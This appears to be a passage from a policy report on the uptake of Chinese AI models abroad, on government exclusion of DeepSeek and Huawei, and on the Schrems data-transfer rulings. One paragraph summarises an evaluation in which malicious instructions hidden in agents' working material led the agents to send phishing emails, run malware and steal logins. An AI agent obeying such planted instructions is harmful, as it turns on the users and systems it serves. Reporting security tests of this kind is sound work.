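In *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) tracked monthly visits from 135 countries to seven American and thirteen Chinese chatbot services. They used estimates from the web-traffic company Similarweb. Visits to the Chinese services rose from 136 million in December 2024, about 3% of the total, to 763 million in February 2025, or 13%. Their share then fell to about 6% by August, as visits to them declined and visits to American services kept rising. These totals include visits from China itself, so the share abroad was lower.

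The Chinese share grew in every country between 2024 and 2025. In Yemen it rose from 5.1% to 35.3%, and in the United States from 0.4% to 4.4%. The largest gains were in Russia, the Middle East, Africa and South America, and the smallest were mostly in countries allied or cooperating with the United States.

Counts of website visits leave out phone apps, models that people run on their own computers, and requests that software sends directly to a model. Leaving out local use probably makes Chinese models look less popular than they are, because people can download many of them but few of the leading American ones. App figures from mid-2025 show a similar pattern to the website visits. According to Wang and Siler-Evans, people had installed DeepSeek's app about a tenth as often as ChatGPT's and Gemini's combined. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded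 in 140 markets in the weeks after its release, but many of the people who downloaded it may have used it only once.

### Microsoft's estimates by country

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated that DeepSeek's market share in late 2025 was 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, but low in North America and Europe. It also estimated that DeepSeek use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions.

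*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft measures AI use in general, and the DeepSeek shares probably come from the same records. Microsoft counts visits to a list of AI sites by Windows users who have agreed to share diagnostic data, leaving out those with less than 90 minutes of use in a month. In countries where few people share data, it blends the local figure with the world average. It then scales the result up using estimates of how many people own computers and how much of a country's web traffic comes from phones.

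The method is least reliable in some of the countries where DeepSeek looks strongest. Misra and colleagues warn that their data are limited for Russia, Iran and, in part, China. Their list of sites also omits Doubao and Kimi, two of the most visited Chinese chatbots in the RAND data, so the 89% for China is probably too high.

A large share of a small market can also mean few users. Misra and colleagues estimate that only 7.6% of working-age people in both Belarus and Russia use AI, and 5.7% in Cuba. If Microsoft's market-share figures count users, roughly 4% of working-age Belarusians and 3% of working-age Russians and Cubans used DeepSeek.

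Microsoft competes with DeepSeek through its Copilot assistant and has invested heavily in OpenAI. It might gain from playing down DeepSeek's popularity, or from exaggerating it to win support in Washington. It may also become a DeepSeek customer. Liang (2026) reported in *Microsoft considers DeepSeek as OpenAI costs mount* that the company was considering an adapted version of DeepSeek V4 as a cheaper option in one of its Copilot products.

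Microsoft's updated estimates, in *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), put overall AI use at 17.8% of the world's working-age population. The proportion of people using AI had risen by about a quarter in both Belarus and Russia since the first half of 2025. The worldwide figure rose to 18.8% in the second quarter, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). These figures combine all AI services, so they do not show whether DeepSeek has kept its share.

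### What developers choose

OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers send requests to models from many companies through one account. It publishes how many tokens each model processes. In the week to 22 November 2026, the total was 210 trillion tokens, and six of the nine busiest models were Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The Chinese state site China.org.cn gave figures for individual models in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026) and *Los LLM chinos extienden su ventaja en el uso de API* (2026).

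| Model | Tokens in the week (trillions) | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 65.1 | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15.4 | 7% |
| Z.ai GLM 5.3 Flash | 12.2 | 6% |
| Tencent Hy4 Flash | 10.2 | 5% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 4.3 | 2% |
| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 2% |
| Three American models in the top nine, combined | 19.2 | 9% |
| All models outside the top nine | about 80 | 38% |

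No Qwen model was in the top nine, although Fortune (2026) had placed the Qwen family fourth in August, just ahead of Kimi. Rankings on OpenRouter change quickly because a developer can switch models by editing a line of code.

Some of this traffic may come from Chinese developers, since Chinese was the second most common language for prompts on OpenRouter by late 2025 (Shah, 2025, *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*). Figures for American companies avoid this problem. These companies sent 4.5% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models in the first half of 2025 and more than 30% in every week from 8 February 2026, according to Quartz (2026). Fortune reported a record 58% by mid-July. The companies had plenty of American models to choose from, and the June 2026 cutoff does not explain why they switched, because it blocked foreigners.

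OpenRouter is still a poor guide to the whole market. Shah's article described the Chinese share of its tokens as nearly 30% of "total global use", but many large companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider and never appear in the data. Developers who use a marketplace are also more likely to be comparing prices. Token counts also don't show how many people use a model, since one company running an automated program overnight can use more tokens than thousands of people chatting.

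American models do better when usage is measured by spending. Writing and changing software is the largest category of spending on OpenRouter, and Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of that spending in the November data. Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%, though it processed only 2% of all tokens. Some developers therefore pay for a Chinese model to do valuable work, as well as using the cheapest Chinese models in bulk.

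### Downloads and subscriptions

Qwen's popularity shows more clearly in downloads. BestHub's *Chinese LLMs Surge Ahead*, a second-hand summary, reports that by January 2026 people had downloaded Qwen models more than a billion times from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. It puts the Chinese share of downloads at 17.1% and the American share at 15.8%. CAISI found in September 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

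A download count is a poor measure of how much people use a model. An automated system may download the same file hundreds of times, while a company that downloads a model once can serve a million customers with it.

Subscription figures can instead understate use. ChinaFile cites an estimate by Ramp, a financial services firm with more than 50,000 American business customers, that 0.1% of US businesses subscribed to DeepSeek. It also cites Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm a16z, who said 80% of the start-ups that approached the firm were using a Chinese open model. Start-ups seeking investment are not typical businesses, but the figures also differ because Ramp estimated subscriptions and Casado described use. A start-up that runs Qwen on its own computers, or pays an American company to host DeepSeek, sends no money to China and would not count as a DeepSeek subscriber.

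WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* reports that start-ups often pay hosting companies to run Chinese models so that their data stays in the United States. These start-ups may use a Chinese model every day even if they don't trust Beijing with their data.

### Which explanations the data can separate

Price explains much of developers' choice of models. An OpenRouter analyst quoted by Quartz said that open Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than the top American ones. Lindy, an American start-up, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive says this saves millions, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*.

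But price does not fully explain even developers' choices. Tunguz (2025), an investor, cites an OpenRouter study in which demand responded only weakly to price, and companies kept paying more for models they used in critical work. A lower price per token also does not always mean a lower bill. In September 2025, CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

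Price explains even less of ordinary users' choice of chatbot, since all the main services have free versions and Wang and Siler-Evans estimate that about 98% of ChatGPT's users pay nothing. They also doubt that language support or diplomacy made much difference. Chinese models had nearly caught up with American ones in the number of languages they claimed to support, and few people choose a chatbot because of diplomatic announcements. Wang and Siler-Evans think quality was the main barrier, because Chinese services gained users everywhere once R1 came close to the American models.

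Availability is the most convincing explanation for DeepSeek's popularity in Belarus, Cuba and Russia. Microsoft notes that US services face restrictions in the places where DeepSeek is strongest, so many people there may have had no easy way to use ChatGPT. DeepSeek attracted few users in Israel and South Korea, where people already had good alternatives. But availability cannot explain the growth among American companies.

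Apps that come preinstalled on Chinese phones could matter in Africa and elsewhere, but neither dataset can be used to test this. RAND's data excludes apps, and Microsoft estimates phone use from desktop use, assuming that people use AI similarly on both. Microsoft mentions partnerships with Huawei and integration with telecom services in Africa, which would put DeepSeek in front of people who had not looked for it.

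Government restrictions probably explain only part of the low use in Europe and North America. Most of the restrictions ChinaFile describes cover official devices, so private users are still free to use the models.

The effect of distrust is harder to isolate. Chinese services gained least in countries friendly to the United States, which is consistent with distrust of Beijing. But these countries also tend to be richer and have full access to American services. Wang and Siler-Evans found that poorer countries had higher Chinese shares, even after accounting for political freedom. The relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.25), so income accounts for only about 6% of the variation between countries. They did not test whether public distrust of China or national bans explained any of the rest.

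Reports of censorship appeared within days of R1's release, while visits were still rising fast, so the fall from 13% to 6% during 2025 was probably not a delayed reaction to them. In March OpenAI added a popular image generator to ChatGPT, which greatly increased its traffic, and some of DeepSeek's early visitors had probably just been curious. Ramp's economist told ChinaFile that some businesses tried DeepSeek and then moved to cheap, capable models from American companies.

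Marketplace data could separate some of these motives. If developers paid more to run DeepSeek on an American host than on DeepSeek's own servers, and both services were equally fast and reliable, the price difference would suggest how much they feared data exposure. If they also preferred a retrained version without the political restrictions, at the same price and quality, that would be evidence that they were concerned about the model's behaviour.

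### The case that censorship rarely matters to buyers

ChinaFile argues that most users care about performance and cost, and that censorship seldom affects what they need a model to do. Carl Franzen, executive editor of the technology site VentureBeat, told ChinaFile that a business's chatbot is more likely to get the question "Where is my order?" than one about Taiwan. One Reddit user said that China's internal affairs were not his concern and that he "would just like some computer plz". Ryan Fedasiuk, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, thinks Chinese AI companies "probably won't be punished for being Chinese".

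App data partly support this view. According to a 2025 a16z report cited by ChinaFile, 22 of the 50 generative AI apps with the most monthly users were Chinese, and 19 of those had most of their users outside China. But many of these users may not have known their app was Chinese, so they had not necessarily considered its censorship and accepted it.

The argument is strongest for narrow business tasks and much weaker for newsrooms, schools and general-purpose assistants, whose users can ask about anything.

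### Whether the problems reach ordinary tasks

The best reply to ChinaFile's argument is that a buyer cannot be sure political training affects only political answers. Yaqiu Wang makes this point in her warning about other subjects, and the party slogans in R1's answers about tourism give it some support.

Code is a better test, because a security flaw is easier to identify than a slanted sentence. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike published a study of code written by R1. The code had security vulnerabilities in 19% of cases when the request contained no political detail, and in 27.2% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, while Western models almost always complied.

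These results show that political associations can affect a task with no political content. CrowdStrike did not think DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write unsafe code, and suggested that the flaws were a side effect of training the model to follow the party line. The study covers one old model, and CrowdStrike sells security products. The findings give most companies little reason to worry, because their requests never mention Tibet or Falun Gong. The risk is much more serious for a Tibetan charity building a donations page.

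Faults are riskier still when a model acts as an agent, because it can do damage by sending emails, changing files or running programs before anyone reads its output. CAISI hid malicious instructions in the material that agents were working on and measured how often the agents followed them. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

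This is a security weakness, and CAISI's test provides no evidence that Beijing put it there. Criminals could exploit it as easily as a government could. Buyers still have to take it into account, but someone who rejected DeepSeek because of it would not be reacting to state influence.

### A worked adoption decision

A simple rule shows how two sensible buyers can look at the same evidence and choose differently. A buyer adopts the foreign model if the yearly saving is greater than the yearly probability of harmful interference multiplied by the loss it would cause. Harmful interference means the home state's influence changes the model's output in a way that hurts the buyer. All the numbers below are invented.

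| | Software start-up | Public broadcaster |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly saving | $300,000 | $40,000 |
| Yearly probability of harmful interference | 1% | 10% |
| Cost if it happens | $2 million | $3 million |
| Expected yearly cost | $20,000 | $300,000 |
| Decision | Adopt | Reject |

The start-up uses the model to write code for a booking system, so political training would have little effect on the code. The broadcaster would use it to summarise foreign news, including stories about Taiwan and Xinjiang, and could lose the public's trust if it aired a slanted summary.

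Dividing the saving by the cost gives the highest probability each buyer could accept, which is 15% for the start-up and 1.3% for the broadcaster. If both put the probability at 5%, the start-up would use the model and the broadcaster would not. New evidence that raised everyone's estimate from 1% to 5% would change only the broadcaster's decision, so total use might hardly change.

The start-up's answer would change if it let the model run as an agent with access to customers' payments. If interference could cost $40 million, even a 1% probability would mean an expected cost of $400,000 a year, more than the start-up saves. The broadcaster could sensibly use the model to sort invoices. It would then appear in the adoption figures as a user of a Chinese model, even though it had rejected that model for news.

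A full calculation would also include the risks of the alternative. If the broadcaster thought an American model had a 4% chance of harmful interference, and that the interference would cost the same, the Chinese model's extra risk would be 6 percentage points. The expected cost of that extra risk is $180,000 a year, still far more than the saving.

The rule covers only the buyer's own losses. If the start-up added a chatbot that gave a customer a slanted answer about Taiwan, and the customer never noticed, the start-up would lose nothing and have no reason to switch models.

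## Huawei and DeepSeek: how governments exclude a foreign supplier

A government can act against a foreign supplier even when individual buyers have no reason to switch. It can label the company a high-risk supplier, meaning one that a foreign state could direct, and ban public bodies or whole industries from buying from it. Governments developed this approach for Huawei, a Chinese company and the world's largest seller of telecoms equipment. Several restricted DeepSeek within weeks of the release of its R1 model in January 2025.

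### Why governments acted without proof of a planted weakness

The argument for restricting Huawei was about what Beijing could demand of it later. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. No government has published proof that Huawei hid a weakness in its equipment for the Chinese state to use, and the company said it would not spy for anyone. But a foreign customer can't check whether Huawei has received an order, and has little reason to expect a Chinese court to block one.

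Such an order would matter because a network operator depends on its supplier for years after the sale. The operator installs the supplier's updates to fix faults and close security holes, but an update could also introduce a new weakness. An inspector who finds nothing wrong in this year's software has learned little about next year's. A hosted AI model carries the same risk, while a downloaded one does not change until its user replaces it.

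Huawei's equipment creates all three exposures. A compromised network could leak calls and messages, stop working, or behave in ways its operator did not intend. Official statements often give the reason simply as "security", perhaps because a government that fears all three does not have to decide which is most likely.

### What Britain's testing centre could check

Britain put more effort into inspection than most countries did. In November 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. Security-cleared staff there examine Huawei's products and source code. Huawei owns the centre, but a board led by a government official oversees it. The accountants Ernst & Young found no major concerns about the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters.

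The centre had 38 staff by the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations that year. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators. Some were elementary, such as default login details. An attacker who knew about the flaws and could reach the equipment might have read users' traffic or disabled parts of the network.

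The board blamed "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency responsible for the technical findings, did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. This is evidence against sabotage in the products examined, but criminals or any government could still exploit the flaws, and a deliberate flaw would be hard to recognise among hundreds of accidental ones.

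The centre also struggled to confirm that it was inspecting the right software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into binaries, the machine instructions that the equipment runs. Reading the source code is useful only if the equipment runs binaries built from it. The centre therefore tried to build binaries from Huawei's source code and compare them with the ones Huawei supplied.

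By the end of 2018, only one of four trial products had a repeatable build, and it was for a version that no British operator could use. The obstacle was Huawei's build process, which relied on outdated tools and on virtual machines that contained leftovers from earlier work. After eight years of inspections, the board still could not be confident that the code its experts had read was the code running in British networks. Even a perfect match would not have shown that the code was safe.

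Huawei offered to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering. The board called this an initial budget for "as yet unspecified activities". According to Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear*, a later report found considerable progress in some areas but "no overall improvement" in quality over three years.

A buyer can easily confirm that two copies of an open-weight AI model are identical, but nobody can read the model's billions of parameters the way an inspector reads source code.

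### Britain's reversal in 2020

In its 2019 advice, the NCSC still considered inspection and oversight the best way to manage the risk from Huawei. The government took a similar view in January 2020, when it let operators use Huawei equipment in their 5G networks but kept the company out of the most sensitive parts and capped its share of the rest at 35%. American officials had pressed for a complete ban and warned that the decision could affect intelligence sharing.

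In May 2020 the United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei by requiring chipmakers anywhere in the world to get an American licence if they used American technology to make chips Huawei had designed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar components, which would make them harder to vet. In July the British government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year, and told them to remove existing Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

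China's intelligence law did not change between January and July 2020, and the UK government already knew about the poor engineering. The sixth report of the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) described a flaw of "national significance", according to Converge Digest. But the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) said it had no input into the government's decisions on Huawei.

The sanctions gave ministers a real technical reason to change course. They also let ministers do what Washington and many of their party's MPs wanted without admitting that the January decision had been wrong. The timing therefore shows that the sanctions mattered, but not how much of the reversal was due to the technical problem rather than political pressure.

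### Europe's guidance and the attempt to make it binding

In January 2020 the European Union issued its 5G toolbox, a set of voluntary measures to reduce the risk from telecoms suppliers. About ten member states removed Huawei and its smaller Chinese rival ZTE, according to Agence Europe. The stated reason was the companies' exposure to "highly intrusive third-country national intelligence and data security laws", so here too the concern was what a foreign state could demand.

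The European Commission, the EU's executive, endorsed these concerns in 2023 and urged hesitant governments to act, according to *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism*, a commentary by the law firm CMS. Euronews (2026) describes years of frustration in Brussels over how unevenly countries had used the toolbox.

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed making exclusion binding through a revised Cybersecurity Act (CSA2). The proposal covers "non-technical risks". Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026) explains that these include the likelihood that a foreign state could influence a supplier to disrupt its service or hide vulnerabilities in its products. This report calls the first risk access exposure and the second behaviour exposure.

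Under the original text of the EU Cybersecurity Act 2, the Commission or at least three member states could request an EU-wide risk assessment. If this confirmed the suspected risk from a country, the Commission could list the country and class suppliers under that country's control as high-risk. These suppliers would automatically lose access to EU funding, standard-setting and public contracts, according to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States' Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026). Mobile operators would have up to 36 months to remove the suppliers' components from the key parts of their networks.

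National governments objected to both the powers and the deadline. Tar (2026), in *EU govts want revised cybersecurity supply-chain rules to give them more control*, reported in July that many wanted more say over decisions on suppliers and countries. They also proposed a deadline that would vary with the level of risk and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*. In September, El Español's *El Parlamento Europeo reduce a dos años el plazo* (2026) reported that the European Parliament's text cut the deadline to two years, while Spain wanted four.

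By the end of November, member states had dropped the plan to designate countries because they feared economic retaliation from Beijing. Citing Politico, Kitson (2026) reports in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* that regulators will instead assess individual companies and keep the power to ban or remove dangerous equipment. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, criticised the change and suggested that failing to name adversaries could weaken the EU's influence.

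Huawei could therefore still face exclusion, as Le Monde Informatique notes in *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). But assessing companies one at a time is slower, and a new supplier from the same country would start without a label. The proposal is not yet law. In February, DLA Piper expected adoption in late 2026 or, more likely, 2027 (*EU Commission looks to strengthen EU cybersecurity resilience and capabilities*, 2026).

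The proposal could eventually affect AI. Euronews lists data centres and cloud services within its scope, so the rules might apply to a Chinese company that hosted a model for a European power grid. They would fit less well if the grid operator downloaded the model and ran it without the company's involvement.

### What exclusion did to Huawei's sales

Huawei lost business in the countries that restricted it but remained the world's largest telecoms equipment supplier. The market-research firm Dell'Oro put Huawei's share of worldwide sales at about 28% in 2019 and 31% in 2020, and it has stayed near 30% since. Much of the loss is not visible in these figures because they include Huawei's large home market, China. Outside China, Huawei had about 18% of sales in 2021, slightly behind Ericsson and Nokia, which had about 20% each.

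In Europe the restrictions affected new networks more than old ones. Strand Consult, a Danish consultancy, surveyed 31 European countries and found that Chinese companies had supplied more than half of the 4G radio equipment in 16 of them, but more than half of the 5G radio equipment in only eight. In Germany, Chinese companies had supplied 59% of the 5G radio equipment by 2022, two years after the toolbox. The German government agreed on a timetable with operators for removing Chinese components only in 2024.

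Replacing equipment is expensive. Britain's government estimated that its 2020 decisions on Huawei would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. In the United States, regulators estimated that removing Huawei and ZTE equipment from the networks of mostly small operators would cost about $5 billion. Congress initially provided $1.9 billion and added most of the rest only at the end of 2024.

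The chief executives of 17 European operators made the same complaint about CSA2 in October 2026. They warned that removing equipment could use up money they needed for 5G and 6G, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026). The Chinese state owns the newspaper and the operators want to avoid the expense, but the British and American figures suggest the cost is real.

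Alliance with the United States helps predict which countries excluded Huawei, but does not fully explain the pattern. Australia, Japan, Britain and Canada all moved to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks, while operators in Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Brazil and South Africa kept buying its equipment. But Hungary and Spain, both US allies through NATO, also kept using Huawei equipment.

Trade with China made some governments more cautious. The EU, for example, backed away from naming countries. But Australia excluded Huawei even though China is its largest trading partner. Replacement costs also matter, because a country that has built much of its network with Huawei equipment has to pay to replace it, while one that is just starting only gives up a cheap supplier. These influences are hard to separate because countries with close economic ties to China often own more Chinese equipment.

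### How countries restricted DeepSeek

Governments restricted DeepSeek much faster than Huawei, probably because doing so was much easier. A ministry can block a chatbot in an afternoon, and in early 2025 few public offices depended on DeepSeek, which had been almost unknown weeks earlier.

The table draws mainly on Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026), a list compiled by Reuters. The Texas entry comes from the OECD's *Texas and Taiwan ban Chinese AI chatbot DeepSeek over security concerns* (2025).

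| Government | Date | What the measure covers | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 2025 | The public app | Data |
| Texas | Early 2025 | State government devices | Data, and Communist Party infiltration of critical infrastructure |
| Taiwan | February 2025 | Use by government departments | Security and data, with censorship as an added concern |
| Australia | February 2025 | All government devices | Security |
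| South Korea | February 2025 | Official use in some ministries, and new downloads of the public app | Security and data |
| India's finance ministry | February 2025 | Employees' official use of AI tools, including ChatGPT | Data |
| Germany | June 2025 | The public app, through a request to Apple and Google | Data |
| Czech Republic | July 2025 | All DeepSeek services in public administration | Data |
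| Netherlands | 2025 | Civil servants' use of the app | Policy on countries with offensive hacking programmes |

Most of these measures apply only to officials. Those aimed at the public cover the app and do not stop a private person from downloading DeepSeek's weights. This approach makes sense if the concern is data, but it does not address political answers trained into the weights.

A company can resolve a complaint about data. In South Korea, DeepSeek admitted that it had not taken some privacy rules into account, and its app became available again at the end of April. It cannot satisfy the Dutch government in the same way, because that government objects to the country DeepSeek comes from. Texas based its ban on both kinds of complaint.

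India's advice was the least specific to China, since it treated ChatGPT and DeepSeek alike. France's privacy regulator said only that it would question DeepSeek. In Russia, by contrast, President Vladimir Putin told the country's largest bank to work with Chinese researchers on AI.

In the United States, individual federal agencies and states imposed their own restrictions on DeepSeek during 2025. The Pentagon's IT agency and the Navy acted first, and by March parts of the Commerce Department had banned DeepSeek from their staff's devices, according to Reuters' *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*. GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek* lists restrictions in Texas, New York, North Carolina and Virginia. BGR's *These US States Have Outlawed DeepSeek* reports that some states also banned other Chinese products, including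 the AI agent Manus and the social app RedNote.

### The American order of 2026

In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security made public an order, issued that summer, requiring civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they have. The order covers 102 agencies, none of which was publicly known to be using DeepSeek, according to *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The department issued it under the same 2018 law on the security of government purchases that the Pentagon used against Anthropic.

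Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives the department's reasons for the order. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the authorities have wide powers to access companies' systems, and US officials' prompts could produce "actionable intelligence". The department also warns that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" and cites research on weaknesses in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

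The order also applies to other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". This makes it broader than most of the 2025 measures, because an American company could run a DeepSeek model entirely on American computers and still be unable to sell the service to a federal agency. Data exposure cannot justify that part of the ban if no data leaves the country. The concern about malware and vulnerabilities can, but it is about what the software might do, not the political views in its answers.

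The order's wording suggests that exclusion does not depend on a model's political content. Perplexity's retrained version of R1 answered the political questions that the original had censored, but the order would presumably exclude it too because it was developed from DeepSeek's model. An agency can ask for an exception if it has a "compelling justification", such as an essential function it could not otherwise perform.

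The stated grounds still do not fully explain why DeepSeek was singled out. It is the only Chinese model named, although Moonshot and Alibaba operate under the same Chinese laws. Johnson (2026) notes in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* that some of the privacy concerns could also apply to other models, including American ones. DeepSeek's fame and the rivalry with China may have influenced the decision.

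A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of "overstretching" national security (Chan, 2026, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*). China's commerce ministry called the US ban on DeepSeek discriminatory and promised "all necessary measures" against actions that caused China substantive harm (Zhang, 2026, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*).

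Private and personal use of DeepSeek remains legal, according to *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026). But experts quoted in *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (The Star, 2026) think the order may influence which models software firms and cloud providers choose. A company that sells one product to both federal and private customers might find it easier to drop DeepSeek than to maintain two versions.

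DeepSeek still led OpenRouter's rankings about a month after the order became public, so its use had not obviously collapsed. The order could still reduce use later, because large companies usually take more than a month to replace a model.

### Whether governments act on a model's values

Governments outside China have excluded DeepSeek mostly on data and security grounds. ChinaFile reached the same conclusion about the first wave of bans. The list of measures is incomplete, and governments may have unstated motives, but they rarely cite political content as an official reason, even though DeepSeek's censorship was widely publicized.

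Taiwan is the clearest partial exception. Its government raised DeepSeek's censorship alongside security and the risk of data reaching China. Taiwan has an unusually direct stake in what DeepSeek's models say about it, since they repeat Beijing's claim to the island. Even there, the ban covered only government departments, so the public could still read those answers.

A US House of Representatives committee accused DeepSeek of spreading Beijing's propaganda, transferring data and copying American models. The Homeland Security order on DeepSeek cites a House select committee report but lists only data and security risks. The federal purchasing rules do address values, and a model that recited Beijing's position on Taiwan might not meet them. But those rules apply to models from every country, and the order does not rely on them.

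Italy's competition regulator investigated whether DeepSeek had failed to warn users that its model could make up false information on any subject. It closed the case after DeepSeek accepted binding commitments. This complaint about reliability would apply to almost any chatbot, and a warning could resolve it.

A Turkish court came closer to acting on political content in July 2025, when it blocked some answers by Grok, the chatbot of the American company xAI, for insulting President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The court did not accuse the US government of influencing those answers.

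Governments can more easily justify restricting a model over data and security than over its opinions. Privacy regulators already have laws to enforce, and an agency can restrict its own devices without proving misuse. To ban public use of a model because of its opinions, a government would have to define an unacceptable slant and, in many democracies, defend the ban against free-speech objections. In the TikTok case, the US Supreme Court relied on data collection alone and avoided deciding whether slanted content could justify a ban.

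China excludes models for their values, since a foreign model that discussed Tiananmen Square freely would fail China's content rules. The rules apply to Chinese and foreign companies alike, so the government can keep a model out without showing that another state has influenced it.

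## The Schrems cases: when a foreign government's legal powers are enough

Governments restricted Huawei over what Beijing could order it to do, without proof that Beijing had ordered anything. Europe's top court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), has applied similar reasoning to the United States, an ally. In 2015 and 2020 it struck down two agreements that let companies send Europeans' personal data to America, because the agreements did not protect the data well enough from US intelligence agencies. The cases concern data exposure, and also provide more than a decade of evidence on whether customers leave when a court confirms their fears.

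### From Snowden's disclosures to the rulings

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists secret documents about its internet surveillance. The documents described PRISM, a programme that collected data from American internet companies. Later that month Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, asked Ireland's data protection commissioner to stop Facebook's Irish subsidiary from sending his data to the United States.

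EU law bars companies from sending personal data to a country that does not protect it adequately, but the European Commission can declare a country's protection adequate. In 2000 it did so for American companies that promised to follow a set of privacy principles called Safe Harbour, and 3,246 companies had signed up by September 2013.

The Irish commissioner rejected Schrems's complaint because he saw no evidence that the NSA had accessed Schrems's data and considered himself bound by the Commission's decision. Schrems went to court, and the Irish judges referred the case to the CJEU. In *Schrems* (2015), the court held that national regulators must examine such complaints. It also annulled Safe Harbour, because the Commission had never established that American law limited the agencies' access to Europeans' data or gave Europeans a remedy.

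A replacement, Privacy Shield, followed in 2016, with written assurances from the US government and an ombudsperson to handle Europeans' complaints. Schrems revised his complaint, and the CJEU (2020) examined those assurances in its second judgment and annulled Privacy Shield too.

### How the court's test works

A country's protection is adequate if it is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The country can use different methods, but they have to work in practice.

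The judges examined the American government's surveillance powers. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets it collect the communications of foreigners abroad. Under PRISM, internet companies had to give the NSA everything sent to or from a "selector", such as an email address. Another programme, Upstream, required the operators of the internet's main cables to let the NSA copy and filter traffic. A presidential order also let the agency tap undersea cables to collect data before it reached the United States. Privacy Shield did not stop any of this, because companies had to ignore its principles whenever they conflicted with national security requirements.

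Schrems did not have to show that the NSA had read his messages. Under both judgments, giving personal data to a public authority interferes with a person's rights even if the data is harmless and the person suffers no inconvenience. The Irish commissioner's demand for evidence would have been almost impossible to meet, since people under secret surveillance rarely find out about it.

Such interference can still be lawful if it is strictly necessary and the law sets clear limits on it. Section 702 failed this part of the test. A special American court approved the surveillance programmes once a year but did not check whether the agencies had chosen each target properly. The statute also contained no limits to protect foreigners. A presidential directive told the agencies to keep their work "as tailored as feasible" but also let them collect data in bulk.

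Finally, the judges asked whether a European could go to an independent court to see, correct or erase the data. The directive gave Europeans no rights they could enforce in American courts. The ombudsperson was no substitute for a court, because she reported to the secretary of state, had no special protection against dismissal and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders.

Critics often object that the EU holds the United States to a standard its own members might not meet. EU treaties leave national security to each member state, so EU law places fewer limits on French or German intelligence agencies than this test requires for American ones. The complaint about inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't change how broad the American powers are.

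### The 2023 agreement and the changes in Washington

The third agreement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, is meant to address both of the court's criticisms. President Joe Biden's 2022 executive order limits surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate. It also created a Data Protection Review Court, which can give the agencies binding orders. Europeans can complain through their national regulator and don't have to show that anyone collected their data.

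Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament who sits on the board of France's data protection authority, challenged the framework in a personal capacity (Allioui, 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*). He argued that the new review court was not independent and that the agencies could still collect data in bulk without prior approval. The EU's General Court, which ranks below the CJEU, dismissed his case on 3 September 2025, and he appealed on 31 October. Nash (2025) called the framework "politically fragile" and vulnerable to changes in Washington in *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe*.

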